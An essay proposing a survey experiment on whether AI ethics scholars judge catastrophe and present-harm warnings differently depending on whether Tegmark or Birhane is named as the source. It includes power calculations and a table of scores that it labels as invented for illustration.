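The public reacts to some labels from the AI dispute. Rethink Priorities showed each of about 2,100 Americans the names of several ideas connected with effective altruism, descriptions without the names, or both. "Longtermism" did badly in all three versions, including the one without names, so the unfamiliar name can't be the whole problem. People evidently also disliked the idea, or at least a description of it that mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away".

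In a separate study of about 1,200 British adults, Rethink Priorities found that "AI safety" was among the best-liked items, averaging 6.00 on a seven-point scale, against 4.75 for longtermism. Effective altruism scored between the two. Prediction-market traders had wrongly expected the British to prefer "effective giving" to AI safety. So people can like the idea of AI safety without liking the philosophy that led some of its advocates to it. Open Philanthropy funded part of this research, and the result was unflattering to longtermists, which is a reason to trust it.

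But respondents reacted to a label for an idea, not to a speaker, and liking a cause doesn't show that they would believe a warning. They did not have to judge whether AI could kill everyone, and they didn't learn that many people who work on AI safety are longtermists. Field's experiment on AI warnings comes closest to testing the effect of the speaker, but he changed the text along with the author. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to give AI ethics scholars the same warning under different names.

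### An experiment for AI ethics scholars

Such an experiment needs two claims, one about catastrophe and one about a present harm, and two named sources, one from the safety camp and one from the ethics camp. Pairing each claim with each source gives four combinations. Researchers would normally have to invent the attributions, and scholars might notice or resent the deception.

The 2025 appeal to Pope Leo avoids this problem, because Max Tegmark and Abeba Birhane both belonged to the group behind it. It also contains both kinds of claim, one about inequality and one about superintelligence. An experimenter could truthfully attribute either passage to "a group that included Max Tegmark" or "a group that included Abeba Birhane", and ask readers how much they agree with it.

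The following scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented to show what two of the explanations predict.

| Passage | Source explanation: Tegmark named | Source explanation: Birhane named | Content explanation: Tegmark named | Content explanation: Birhane named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Inequality | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In the source columns, replacing Tegmark's name with Birhane's adds 2 points to the passage on superintelligence and 0.5 to the one on inequality. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 1.5 points. It matters more than either gain because an equal gain for both passages would show that scholars care about names, but wouldn't explain why they accept one kind of warning and dismiss the other.

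Interactions are expensive to measure. Suppose the true interaction is 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average). Suppose also that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For this, the interaction has to be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the estimate. If each person rates one passage under one name, the number of people needed is

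N = 16 × (2.8 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 1,400.

About 10 per cent of the experts Field invited to his survey responded. At that rate, 1,400 responses would take 14,000 invitations, and AI ethics is too small a field for that. Roytburg and Miller's sample contains 1,349 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences over six years. At the sample's average of 3.2 different authors per paper, that is about 4,300 people, of whom about 430 would respond. Authors who publish only in journals would add to this, but probably not enough to reach 1,400 responses.

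A much smaller sample, around 90 people, would be enough to detect an interaction as large as the effect Cohen found, even if each person rated a single passage. In his test without quotations, the party label moved opinion by about 1.2 standard deviations. But scholars know more about AI than Cohen's students knew about an invented welfare plan, so it would be unwise to count on an effect that large.

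The solution is for each person to rate all four combinations. Some people give high scores to everything and some give low ones, and comparing a person's ratings with one another removes these differences. If *r* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the number needed falls to

N = 4 × (1 − *r*) × (2.8 ÷ 0.3)²,

which is about 175 people when *r* is 0.5. That would take 1,750 invitations, which the field can supply. If the study then found no interaction at all, its margin of error would be about 0.2 standard deviations, small enough to rule out a large effect of the speaker's name on the extinction warning in particular.

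But anyone who reads the same passage twice under different names will guess what the study is about. Rethink Priorities faced a milder form of this problem, since people who rate every item compare the items with one another. Using more passages and showing each person each passage only once would help. The added passages could come from other texts that people on both sides wrote together, such as the international AI safety report of January 2025 and Narayanan and Kapoor's joint text with the "AI 2027" group. With eight passages, four of each kind, each scholar could read two of each kind under each camp's name. About 90 scholars would then be enough, provided they reacted to the names similarly across passages.

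The passages should include some evidence, because Tappin and McKay's results suggest that a single sentence without evidence would exaggerate the influence of the name. The invitation should also come from members of both camps, because a scholar who distrusts AI Impacts may answer differently, or not at all, if AI Impacts sends it.

An interaction would not prove that the scholars were unreasonable. If Birhane, who studies present harms, supports a ban on superintelligence, that is better evidence for the ban than Tegmark's support, because people already expected his. To estimate how much of the effect is reasonable, the researchers could ask participants beforehand how likely they think each person is to support such a ban. If the effect is reasonable, the name should matter most to participants who least expected that person's support.

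This test alone cannot distinguish the selection explanation from the content explanation, because both predict that the name will make no difference. The selection explanation also predicts that linguists and sociologists will respond to the evidence in the passages differently from computer scientists. The researchers could record each person's training and compare the groups, though each would be small. To learn whether people choose a camp because of their beliefs or get them from the camp, someone would have to question students before they choose a field and again several years later.

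The same experiment would work on safety researchers, who might be less receptive to the passage on inequality when Birhane's name is on it. Before seeing any results, each camp could also predict how strongly the names would affect its own members and the other side's. The students in Cohen's study expected their opponents to follow their own group but thought they themselves did not.
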